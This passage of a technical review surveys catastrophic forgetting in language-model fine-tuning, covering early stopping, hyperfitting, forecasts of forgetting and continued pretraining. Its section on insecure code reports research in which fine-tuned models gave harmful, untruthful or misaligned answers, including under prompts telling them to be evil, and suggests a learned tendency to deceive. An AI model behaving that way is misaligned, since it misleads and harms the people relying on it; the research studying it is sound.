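| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Long training did almost no harm when the model could already answer questions about the facts in the fine-tuning data. When it could not, the model got many questions wrong that it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning.

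Early stopping helped because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best checkpoint, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set barely changed accuracy at that checkpoint, but made a large difference after 50 epochs, which grew with the share of unknown facts.

The researchers summarised this with a regression:

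accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has fitted, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training facts are unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.415, or 40.1%, for a model that has fitted all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones. Once the model has fitted everything, the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. The actual accuracies for such a training set were 43.0% and 38.8%, so both predictions were too low, but the predicted drop was about the right size. With twice as many unknown facts, the last term would be twice as large.

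New facts may interfere with old ones when the model represents them in similar ways. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points from its peak when the invented places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 points when they had random codes for names. Gekhman and colleagues had suspected that the model was learning a habit of giving answers it had no basis for, but that would not explain the difference, since the habit should have developed in both cases.

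Unusually, the questions in the 2024 study's development set did not overlap with the training facts, so accuracy on them measured how well the model could use what it already knew, which was the ability at risk. The researchers also tested seven kinds of question that appeared in neither set. Accuracy on these fell too, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the familiar kinds. The researchers acknowledge that the best stopping point for these questions may have been different.

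Early stopping also meant that the model learned few of the new facts, which the accuracy figures do not measure. Kaplan and colleagues show clearly how learning new facts conflicted with retaining old ones in Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Within one or two epochs the model had learned the question format, and accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Stopping at the peak would suit somebody who only wanted the format, but no stopping point was good for teaching the new facts without losing old ones. A KL penalty towards a checkpoint from the end of the first epoch reduced the fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts, so the conflict came from the training method and was not inevitable.

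### Twenty epochs on 2,000 pieces of fiction

If overfitting caused forgetting, a model that overfitted as far as possible should lose nearly all its other abilities. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues came close to testing this in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024). They trained all the weights of several models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, for 20 epochs (5,000 steps), until the training loss was nearly zero. They used a learning rate of only 0.000001 to preserve as much of the pretraining as they could.

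The goal was to improve the models' writing. A model that always picks its most probable next token tends to repeat itself in long passages, and the overfitted models did this much less. Human judges compared the models' continuations of news, fiction and encyclopedia texts with the original ones. The preference column gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge rated the model's text at least as good as the original.

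| Model | Perplexity on unseen text | Preference | MMLU, no solved examples | MMLU, five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 12.7 | 17.1 | 46.4% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, after | 94.7 | 45.2 | 44.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 13.1 | 25.6 | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 103 | 42.9 | 58.9% | 60.2% |

Perplexity rose because the models' predictions had become extremely confident. On average, Llama gave its most likely next token a probability of 74% after training, compared with 48% before. That leaves less probability for every other token, and an author often uses one of those. If the actual next token's probability drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss at that position triples, from 2.3 to 6.9. This doesn't affect the model's own writing as long as its most likely token is sensible.

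Held-out loss never fell during this training, so the usual procedure would have restored the starting model and discarded the improvement in writing. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Llama 3.1 8B, trained for 50 epochs to carry out simulated household tasks. Held-out loss was lowest in the first few epochs, but the success rate could keep rising long afterward, even on tasks harder than those in the training data.

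Overall, MMLU scores fell by about 1 point for DeepSeek and 5 to 6 points for Llama. The Llama loss was probably real, because the scoring compared the probabilities of the options and so did not depend on the model writing a letter, and because including five solved examples in the prompt did not reduce the loss.

Results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, were mixed, although the paper concludes that the impact on most tests was very small. Without solved examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 85% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. With examples, it was 90% both before and after, so the model could still do the task. But its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.54 to 0.30 even with examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

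Extreme overfitting evidently doesn't always destroy a model's general knowledge. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B lost about 5 points on MMLU in this study and 28 in the Trento study. The Trento runs used a far higher learning rate, at least nine times as many steps, and a scoring method that depended on the answer letter the model wrote. Any of these could account for much of the difference.

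### Insecure code and truthfulness

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA for one epoch of about 40 steps, using two random seeds (which control chance elements of training), and saved checkpoints along the way.

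One of their tests was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It showed a significant decline in 13 of the runs. For each of these, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which the model did not differ significantly from a control, which was the same model fine-tuned on secure code. They then calculated how much of the new skill, writing insecure code, the model had acquired by that checkpoint:

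task progress = (S₀ − Sₜ) / (S₀ − S_final) × 100%

S measures how secure the model's code is, and it falls as the model learns the task. If S starts at 90, ends at 30 and is 36 at a given checkpoint, progress at that checkpoint is (90 − 36)/(90 − 30) = 54/60, or 90%.

In 11 of the 13 runs, the model had made at least 93% of its progress by the chosen checkpoint, and the average was 99%. The decline came late, with the chosen checkpoint at step 31 or later in seven of those 11 runs.

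The other two runs had no useful stopping point. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had made only 5.9% of its progress at its last acceptable checkpoint, step 3, and Llama 3.1 70B had made none at its own, step 12. Stopping there would have preserved truthfulness, but the models would have learned little or none of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that these models first learned something general, such as a tendency to deceive, which produced both the insecure code and the false answers. But both models kept more than 90% of their progress with the other seed. Whether a model learns a new skill before an existing ability declines can vary between runs on the same data, so a safe stopping point in one run may not be safe in another.

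"No significant difference" is also a weaker result than "no decline". TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a gap of nearly five points can fall short of significance in a simple comparison of two models. The control can also score very differently from the starting model. GPT-4o scored 75.5% before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. Comparing the insecure-code model with the secure-code control does not detect forgetting that both kinds of code cause equally. The study is good evidence of the harm specific to insecure code, but weaker evidence of how much general ability a model ordinarily loses in fine-tuning.

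Early stopping did worse when the training data was closer to the abilities under test. The researchers also trained the models on reckless medical advice and tested them on separate questions about harm, deception and power. All 12 models got worse on these questions, and none had an acceptable checkpoint that kept 90% of the progress in training loss. TruthfulQA scores fell in seven of the 12, and four of those seven had such a checkpoint. The paper reports this as four of six because it leaves out a model with no acceptable checkpoint at all.

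### When early stopping can work

Let S(t) be the model's score on the new skill at checkpoint t, and A(t) its score on an old ability. Somebody who needs a skill of at least s, and can accept a loss of at most δ, needs a checkpoint where

S(t) ≥ s and A(t) ≥ A(0) − δ

If the skill rises steadily and the old ability falls steadily, such a checkpoint exists only if the skill reaches s before the loss of the old ability exceeds δ. Otherwise no stopping rule can help, whatever it monitors. No such checkpoint existed in the two failed TruthfulQA runs, or in the Qwen experiment if the goal was to learn the new facts.

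To find the checkpoint at which to stop, the trainer has to measure the old ability as well as held-out loss.

These invented figures show how the choice of measure changes the result:

| Step | Held-out loss | Questions on the new domain | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 30% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 41% | 59% |
| 200 | 2.17 | 48% | 59% |
| 300 | 2.12 | 50% | 56% |
| 400 | 2.10 | 51% | 53% |
| 500 | 2.11 | 51% | 51% |
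| 600 | 2.13 | 50% | 50% |

With a patience of two, early stopping on held-out loss ends the run at step 600 and restores step 400, where the model has lost seven points on MMLU. Choosing by MMLU alone selects the starting model, which has had no fine-tuning. A better rule is to choose the checkpoint with the best score on the new domain among those that have lost no more than two points on MMLU. This selects step 200, which scores three points lower than step 400 on the new domain but six points higher on MMLU. If the job requires 50% on the new domain, the earliest candidate is step 300, where MMLU has fallen by four points. The trainer must then accept a larger drop on MMLU or change something other than the stopping point.

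The same approach works against other harms, such as memorisation. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a rule that ends training when the model reproduces too much of its training text, and reports that the rule is simple and effective.

Monitoring an ability protects only the parts of it that the test covers. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training Qwen3-235B early, and the resulting model appeared safe under ordinary prompts. They also gave their early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. With three of these prompts, the stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the control.

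The interval between checkpoints matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints in 40 steps, whereas the Trento tables go from the starting model straight to epoch 2, about 9,000 steps later. In between, there could have been a brief period when the model had learned something and lost little. Kalajdzievski is more pessimistic, concluding that early stopping cannot avoid forgetting.

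## Predicting forgetting from training loss and from short trial runs

Kalajdzievski's claim about early stopping comes from an attempt to predict forgetting from the fine-tuning loss. If such predictions work, a trainer can estimate forgetting without running benchmarks. The January 2024 experiment used Llama 2 7B chat, an older instruction-tuned model from Meta. Researchers have since tried to predict forgetting in more detail, such as which school subjects a model will get worse at or whether it will forget a particular fact.

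### Agreement with the starting model

Kalajdzievski wanted a measure that could detect changes accuracy misses. One early run trained the model for 200 steps on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy on ARC's Challenge questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned and starting models gave the same answer to just 67.2% of the questions.

The other 32.8% include answers that changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong option to another, so only some of them were forgotten. Based on the two accuracy figures, between 2.1% and 17.5% of the questions went from right to wrong.

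The forgetting measure applies the same comparison to plain text, using Wikipedia articles from a test set called WikiText-103. It is a cross-entropy loss, but the target at each position is the token the starting model predicts, not the one that comes next in the article. If the starting model gives its predicted token a probability of 0.6 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.4, the loss at that position rises from 0.51 to 0.92. The measure is above zero even before fine-tuning because the starting model gives its predicted tokens probabilities below 1.

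### A straight line between learning and forgetting

In the main experiment, Kalajdzievski trained the model with LoRA on OpenOrca and, separately, on news articles from September 2023. Each run lasted 260 steps with 32 examples per step, and the ranks went from 8 to 256. The analysis leaves out the first 50 steps. On each dataset, the measurements from all six ranks lay close to a single line:

forgetting = s − c × fine-tuning loss

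| Dataset | c | s | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 1.7334 | 2.0481 | 0.945 |
| News | 1.0615 | 3.1285 | 0.974 |

R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the line accounts for. When the fine-tuning loss is 0.2 lower, forgetting is about 0.35 higher on OpenOrca and 0.21 higher on News.

A second formula, a power law, uses the number of trainable parameters P and the number of steps N in place of the loss:

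forgetting = K − C[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

For News, the constants are K = 1.085, C = 0.00297, a = 11,000, b = 97.8, α = 0.0458, β = 0.1044 and ρ = 7.60. At rank 8, the model has about 20 million trainable parameters, and the formula gives a forgetting score of 0.93 after 130 steps and 0.97 after 260. At rank 256, with 640 million trainable parameters, it gives 1.02 after 260 steps. Doubling the training time therefore adds about as much forgetting as multiplying the trainable parameters by 32. (The paper's appendix gives 640 million as the count for rank 8, but its other figures show that this is the count for rank 256.)

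The power law fits slightly better than the line, with an R² of 0.960 on OpenOrca and 0.977 on News. But these figures measure fit to the same runs used to choose each formula's constants, and fitting those runs is easier than predicting new ones. Neither formula covers the first 50 steps, and the power law gives absurd values as N approaches zero.

A harder test in an appendix applies the OpenOrca formulas to other ways of training on the same data, including full fine-tuning, much higher LoRA ranks, training only the top three layers, and IA3, a method with 1.1 million trainable parameters. The power law held up fairly well, with an R² of 0.871, but the line's R² dropped to 0.185. With IA3 and with the top three layers, the model forgot more than expected from its fine-tuning loss. Two runs with the same loss can therefore differ in forgetting if they train different parts of the model.

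### What the line implies for early stopping

Stopping earlier reduced forgetting in these runs but left the model with a higher fine-tuning loss. No combination of rank and number of steps gave the same fine-tuning loss with much less forgetting. This result applies to LoRA training of one model, before overfitting sets in. The experiment varied only the dataset, the rank and the number of steps, and other settings, such as the learning rate, can change the trade-off. Mixing in pretraining data also changes it, and researchers have fitted separate laws for that.

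This is consistent with the benefit Gekhman and colleagues found, because their early stopping skipped a long period of training that improved the model's fit to the training facts but not its test accuracy.

The size of the News dataset is also unclear. The paper describes it as the text of 100 web articles and says that every training example was unique. But 260 steps with 32 examples of 512 tokens make 4.26 million tokens, or about 42,600 per article, which is far too long for ordinary news. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain this. The examples may have overlapped or repeated, or the number of articles may be wrong. The fitted curves suggest that the number is wrong, since they put the loss at about 2.0 after 260 steps even at rank 256. A model trained on 100 ordinary articles dozens of times would probably have memorised much of them and reached a far lower loss.

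A single forgetting score also doesn't show which abilities the model lost. Kalajdzievski gave 50 harmful requests to the starting model and to the models trained on News and OpenOrca. The starting model refused 32, the News model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16. But the News model lost more accuracy on ARC, where its score dropped substantially and the OpenOrca model's changed little.

### Forecasting MMLU from 100 steps

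*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's MMLU score directly. It represents each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen are properties of the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and its perplexity under the starting model. The other ten come from a 100-step trial run and include measures of how steadily the loss falls and how far the weights move. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs predicts the score from these numbers.

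The researchers did more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and set aside 370 of them for testing. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Information used | Error |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation of the trial run's held-out loss | 7.43 |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 |
| Scores of other, cheaper models | 2.11 |
| Dataset and trial-run features | 1.47 |

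With both kinds of feature, 95% of the predictions were within three points of the true score. Loss alone predicted the score poorly, which fits the Trento finding that perplexity can improve while MMLU collapses. The predictions may have been accurate partly because the runs differed so much. About 56% of the test runs finished below 50% on MMLU and only 3% finished above 70%, and it is easier to tell severe forgetting from mild forgetting than to rank several mild cases.

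The method needs a new collection of finished runs for every starting model. The error was 5.02 points with 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs on Qwen2-0.5B. With an error of five points, the method can't reveal a typical small loss, though it would still warn of a collapse.

The forecasts may also reflect failures to answer in the required format. In one example, TuneAhead correctly predicted a very low score, and the finished model scored 20.2% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then lowered the learning rate, changed two other optimiser settings and removed duplicates and outliers from the data, which raised the score to 48.7%. They made all these changes together, so it is unclear which ones helped.

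### Which old examples a model forgets

An average score doesn't show which answers will change. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict this for fine-tuning that corrects a single wrong answer. They trained a model on one question it had got wrong, usually for 30 steps, then retested it on questions from its earlier instruction training. The model now incorrectly answered between 1% and 10% of the questions it had previously got right.

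What a model forgets can seem unrelated to what it has just learned. After FLAN-T5, a Google model, learned the right answer to a question about public relations research, it no longer labelled two questions about losing weight quickly as having the same meaning.

A simple forecast uses only how often each old question has been forgotten after earlier corrections. Jin and Ren's best method adds a trained network that compares the old question with the new one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions of forgetting that were right with the share of forgotten questions that were predicted. A perfect score is 100.

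| Model and training method | Frequency only | Frequency and comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BART0 Large, all weights | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 43.0 |

The comparison helped BART0 a lot but the largest model very little. When BART0 was trained on unfamiliar kinds of task, the full method scored 50.1, compared with 46.2 for frequency alone and 34.9 for the comparison alone. Some old answers are evidently easy to lose whatever the model learns next, and this accounts for much of the forecasts' success.

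The forecasts were still accurate enough to help reduce forgetting. When the researchers corrected some of BART0's errors one after another, its accuracy on old questions fell by 9.3% of its original value. Replaying random old questions during training reduced the drop to 5.8%, and replaying the questions that the method predicted the model would forget reduced it to 1.6%.

### Filling in a table of losses

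Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, moved on to larger models and ordinary fine-tuning tasks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-7B on each of 85 tasks and measured how much each run raised the loss on 141,876 documents from the model's pretraining corpus. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

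The simplest approximation of this table, a rank-1 approximation, gives each task a number α for how much damage it does and each document a number β for how fragile it is, and predicts a loss increase of α × β. A rank-3 approximation adds three such products, so a document can be fragile under some tasks and safe under others. For the OLMo models, rank 1 accounted for more than half of the variation in the table and rank 3 for about 70% or more.

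The pattern was weaker in more capable models. On a shared set of 19 tasks, a rank-3 approximation accounted for more than 88% of the variation in Pythia and MPT, two older model families, but for about 75% in OLMo-7B and 65% in OLMo2.

This pattern lets researchers fill in a new row from a few measurements, much as a film website predicts a customer's ratings from a few earlier ones. Suppose three documents have β values of 1, 3 and 0.5. If a new task raises the loss on the first by 0.03, its α is 0.03, and the predicted increases for the other two are 0.09 and 0.015. The researchers used rank 5 and measured 30 random documents for each new task.

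They compared this with two other methods. One predicts forgetting by adding a number for the task to a number for the document, and the other uses the similarity of the texts. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the paper's units, and these errors can be compared only within a row.

| Model and type of new task | Sum of task and document | Low-rank completion | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
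| OLMo-1B, familiar | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| OLMo-7B, familiar | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.44 |
| MPT, familiar | 13.33 | 10.41 | 13.86 |
| OLMo-7B Instruct, familiar | 15.57 | 13.74 | 13.94 |
| OLMo-1B, unfamiliar | 2.81 | 2.82 | 3.53 |
| OLMo-7B, unfamiliar | 5.83 | 5.76 | 6.16 |
| MPT, unfamiliar | 10.02 | 7.03 | 10.59 |
| OLMo-7B Instruct, unfamiliar | 38.90 | 40.47 | 41.22 |

Low-rank completion was clearly better than the simple sum for MPT, but only slightly better for the two OLMo models without instruction training. The simple sum was better for OLMo-7B Instruct on unfamiliar tasks.

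This method still requires fine-tuning, because the 30 measurements come from the fine-tuned model or from a checkpoint a tenth of the way through training. It removes the need to test the model on every old document. The main use is again to choose documents for replay. Replaying these documents preserved old text better than random replay in most of the experiments, but the researchers found no significant benefit on general benchmarks.

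Similarity between new and old text barely predicted forgetting. Jin and Ren compared words, internal representations and gradients, and in each case the correlation between similarity and forgetting was below 0.1 in magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues found that similar names increased the damage, but they compared closely matched facts of the same kind. Across very different tasks and documents, similarity seems to matter less than fragility.

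### Forecasts that need no fine-tuning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to predict before training started which subjects a model would get worse at. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the activity in one layer of a model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, such as a mathematical definition.

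The method has two steps:

1. Put two solved examples from the fine-tuning data in the prompt and find the 100 features that change most.
2. For each subject, put five solved examples from that subject in the prompt and measure how much the same 100 features change. A large change means that fine-tuning should have a large effect on the subject.

The first step assumes that reading examples changes roughly the same features as training on them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of the 100 features were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most.

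The researchers fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematics problems and compared the forecasts with changes in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlations were 0.81 for Llama, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. These figures overstate the relationship because the researchers selected the subjects with the largest and smallest changes instead of using all 14. The paper's wording could mean that they selected four subjects in total or four from each end. If it was four in total, even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant.

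The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction, although most changes were losses. Engineering had the largest loss in all three models, so anyone who had seen one model's results could have guessed which subject would have the largest loss in the others.

On Qwen, the method gave similar correlations for fine-tuning on code and on health dialogues. It did poorly for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers. The researchers did not test it on continued pretraining, which uses plain documents that lack the solved examples used in the method's first step.

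Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, propose forecasting forgetting in continued pretraining from token counts alone. A model's output layer has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never appears in the new text, every training step lowers its probability. The gradients are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates so that small gradients with a consistent direction still produce full-sized steps. When the researchers trained models on Korean text and froze the output weights with the smallest gradients, forgetting fell by 31–51% in five of the six models, and the models learned Korean just as well.

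To rank corpora by risk, Han and colleagues calculate what share of the tokens in a sample of text from other domains appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. In the table, forgetting is the average rise in loss on the other domains.

| Model | New corpus | Share of rare tokens | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 |
| | Code | 55.9% | 0.080 |
| | Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 |
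| Pythia-1.4B | Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.056 |
| | Code | 55.9% | 0.083 |
| | Korean | 63.2% | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Mathematics | 50.6% | 0.026 |
| | Code | 52.5% | 0.181 |
| | Korean | 61.3% | 0.626 |

Ranking the corpora by their share of rare tokens gives the right order of forgetting for all three models, but there are only three corpora, and most people would have guessed that Korean was the riskiest. The share does not predict the amount of forgetting. In Qwen, code had only 1.9 points more rare tokens than mathematics but caused seven times as much forgetting. Comparisons between models were also weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

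The threshold of 1,000 would need adjusting for a small corpus. The models in the table trained on 40 million tokens, but a few thousand Wikipedia pages contain only a few million, so much more of the vocabulary would count as rare. Missing tokens may also matter less when the new text is ordinary English. When the researchers fine-tuned the two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the whole output layer reduced forgetting by less than 3%.

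### Limits on the risk to a single fact

The expansion of the loss in the first section suggests another way to forecast forgetting, which is to measure how sensitive the model's answers are to small weight changes and predict the effect of a whole run from that. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this on individual facts. They followed each fact's margin, which is ln p for the right answer minus ln p for the most probable wrong one. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is 0.69. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero.

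In each experiment they chose 64 facts the model should keep and fine-tuned it on other facts, usually for 40 steps. They then nudged the weights in eight directions, replayed the run, and recorded how each margin changed. These measurements predicted the effect of other small nudges with a correlation between 0.974 and 0.998 in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Even so, all five predictions about forgetting that Su and Zhang registered in advance missed their targets. The likely reason is that forgetting a fact in Qwen3-0.6B takes a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one for which they had checked the measurements. Watts and colleagues ran into a similar limit when their approximation broke down at high learning rates.

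Su and Zhang then tried a more modest goal, an upper limit on the probability that the model forgets a fact:

probability ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

Here a is the fact's lowest margin during a reference run, minus a small safety distance of 0.01. V is an estimate of how much the margin varies with the order of the training examples, and c is the most that one step can change the margin. R allows for changes in the model's sensitivity during the run. The formula applies only if R is smaller than a.

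When a = 1, V = 0.04 and c = 0.05, the limit is 2.7% if R is 0.4. If R is 0.8, the limit is 63%, which is too high to be useful. Ignoring R gives 0.015%, which may be far too low.

The experiments covered 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. Without R, the limit was below 5% for 81% of the facts, but the model forgot some of these far more often than the limit allowed. This happened in 14 of the 112 combinations, always for facts where R was at least as large as a. With R included, the limit was below 5% for only 24% of the facts, and the model forgot none of them in 34,256 checks. The mathematical proof covers a simplified version of the model, so the evidence for real models comes from these tests.

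The method requires a complete reference run, so it cannot predict forgetting before the first run. It estimates whether the model would forget a fact if the trainer repeated the run with the examples in a different order. The trainer could instead repeat the run in different orders, since 59 repeats without forgetting show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. The extra measurements take as much compute as 38 runs when each run is 40 steps long and 68 runs when each is 80, so repetition takes less compute at 80 steps. The tests also used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the margins stopped responding in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps.

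### What each forecast requires

| Forecast | What it needs | Tests beyond the original data | Usable before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss line and power law (Kalajdzievski) | Measured runs on the same dataset | Other training methods, same model and data | No |
| MMLU score (TuneAhead) | Hundreds of finished runs on the same model and a 100-step trial | New runs on the same model; refitted for two others | After the trial |
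| Effect of one correction (Jin and Ren) | Records of forgetting after earlier corrections | New errors; new kinds of task for BART0 | Yes, once fitted |
| Table of losses (Jin and Ren) | Pretraining documents, runs on other tasks and 30 measurements from the new run | New tasks; refitted for each model | No |
| Subjects affected (Zhang and colleagues) | A sparse autoencoder and solved examples | Three models; two more datasets on one of them | Yes |
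| Rare tokens (Han and colleagues) | The new corpus and a sample of other text | Three corpora on three models | Yes, to rank corpora |
| Limit for one fact (Su and Zhang) | A reference run and many partial replays | New starting points; models up to 14 billion parameters | Only before repeat runs |

Someone training a model on a few thousand Wikipedia pages for the first time has few good ways to predict forgetting. Token counts are available immediately but can only rank corpora, and the feature method needs solved examples, which encyclopedia pages lack. TuneAhead comes closest to predicting a score, but few people have the hundreds of finished runs needed to fit it. A short trial run followed by a direct test on MMLU is more practical. The Trento models declined early, so a trial can reveal serious damage long before the planned end of training. A good trial result does not rule out later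 damage, because some of the declines Schreiber and Goldstein measured came only near the end of the run.

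## Corpora that cost little general ability

Several groups have continued pretraining a model on new text and found that its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Most of their corpora were broader than the one in the Trento study and larger, often far larger. But the experiments also differed in learning rate, in repetition and in how the researchers scored the tests, so breadth is only one possible reason for the smaller losses.

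### Six models and recent web pages

Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six models that had no instruction training. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and from crawls made after each model's knowledge cutoff. A strict quality filter left 6 billion tokens, and a looser one left 40 billion. Only one of the three models compared on both sets learned more from the larger one.

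The researchers measured learning with questions drawn from daily news. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a model gains little by always giving the most common answer. The table shows scores in per cent before and after training, from one run per model. "Recent news" is the average score on true/false and multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff.

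| Model | Learning rate | Recent news | Average of 13 general tests | MMLU | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.000001 | 49.5 → 57.5 | 73 → 73 | 58 → 57 | 79 → 84 | 64 → 58 | 92 → 88 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.000001 | 45.5 → 50.0 | 64 → 65 | 43 → 43 | 62 → 72 | 57 → 50 | 85 → 85 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.00003 | 46.0 → 52.0 | 46 → 47 | 26 → 26 | 38 → 38 | 24 → 24 | 55 → 53 |
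| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000003 | 49.5 → 52.0 | 69 → 69 | 52 → 52 | 74 → 75 | 59 → 59 | 97 → 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000001 | 56.0 → 56.0 | 73 → 73 | 60 → 60 | 83 → 82 | 61 → 61 | 97 → 98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.000001 | 46.5 → 45.5 | 60 → 60 | 33 → 33 | 65 → 65 | 47 → 47 | 77 → 77 |

A non-significant difference would not have ruled out a loss, so the researchers ran an equivalence test. They counted any change smaller than 0.01, or one percentage point, in the thirteen-test average as negligible. To show equivalence, they had to reject both the hypothesis that the true change was a loss of at least 0.01 and the hypothesis that it was a gain of at least 0.01. Both are rejected at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −0.01 and +0.01. The interval ran from −0.001 to +0.007, so the averages before and after training were statistically equivalent.

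This result is an average, so a gain on one test can hide a loss on another. OLMo2-1B lost about seven points on CommonsenseQA but gained ten on BoolQ. It started at 62% on BoolQ, the score for always answering "yes", so some of that gain may have come from no longer defaulting to "yes". Its average over the other twelve tests fell by about half a point. The paper's results also show OLMo2-7B losing four points in arithmetic, although the paper describes CommonsenseQA as the only test on which any model lost more than two.

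The two OLMo2 models lost the most on CommonsenseQA and were among the three that learned the most about recent news. Öncel and colleagues interpret this as a local trade-off between new facts and commonsense reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing in the run shown here but also learned nothing. A run with a learning rate of 0.00001 raised its score on recent news by two points, but the paper gives no general benchmark scores for that run. The evidence that a model can learn a good deal while losing little general ability therefore comes mainly from OLMo2-7B.

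### Old pages in a new crawl

Only 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new, and the content at the others may have changed. FineWeb is deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, because deduplicating across all crawls had lowered the quality of the data.

The old pages act as hidden replay because they keep some of the old loss in the training objective. Suppose a model has one weight, w. Its loss on old text is 2w², which is lowest at w = 0, and its loss on new text is 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Training only on new text moves w to 1 and raises the old loss from 0 to 2. If 65% of the training text is old, the program minimises

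0.65 × 2w² + 0.35 × 2(w − 1)²

The minimum is at w = 0.35, where the loss on old text is only 0.245. The model also learns less, since its loss on new text is 0.845 instead of 0. New and old text conflict less directly in a real network, so old pages can protect earlier abilities while interfering less with new learning.

Öncel and colleagues found that five of the six models improved on questions about events before the cutoff, and they attribute this mainly to the recrawled pages. But the models improved about as much on questions written from pages published after the last training crawl, which the models could not have read. Macro-F1 rose by 0.028 on average on these questions and by 0.027 on those about older events, so part of both gains could come from a general improvement at answering news questions.

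Repeated updates did not add up to a larger loss. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on web pages from three consecutive half-years in turn. Its score on events before the cutoff rose from 0.536 to 0.552 after the first round and was 0.535 after the third. This also fits hidden replay, since every round included old web addresses. No run used only new addresses, so the size of replay's effect is unknown.

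### Learning rates for facts and for general ability

Gemma-3-1B was the only model the researchers trained at a wide range of learning rates. These are some of the results, in per cent, after one pass over the 6 billion tokens. SciQ is a set of school science questions.

| Learning rate | All news questions | Recent news | Average of 13 tests | BoolQ | SciQ | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
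| Starting model | 46 | 46.0 | 46 | 38 | 43 | 46 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.00001 | 48 | 48.5 | 46 | 38 | 43 | 46 | 54 | 56 |
| 0.00003 | 51 | 52.0 | 47 | 38 | 47 | 47 | 54 | 53 |
| 0.0001 | 49 | 52.5 | 49 | 38 | 68 | 55 | 53 | 50 |
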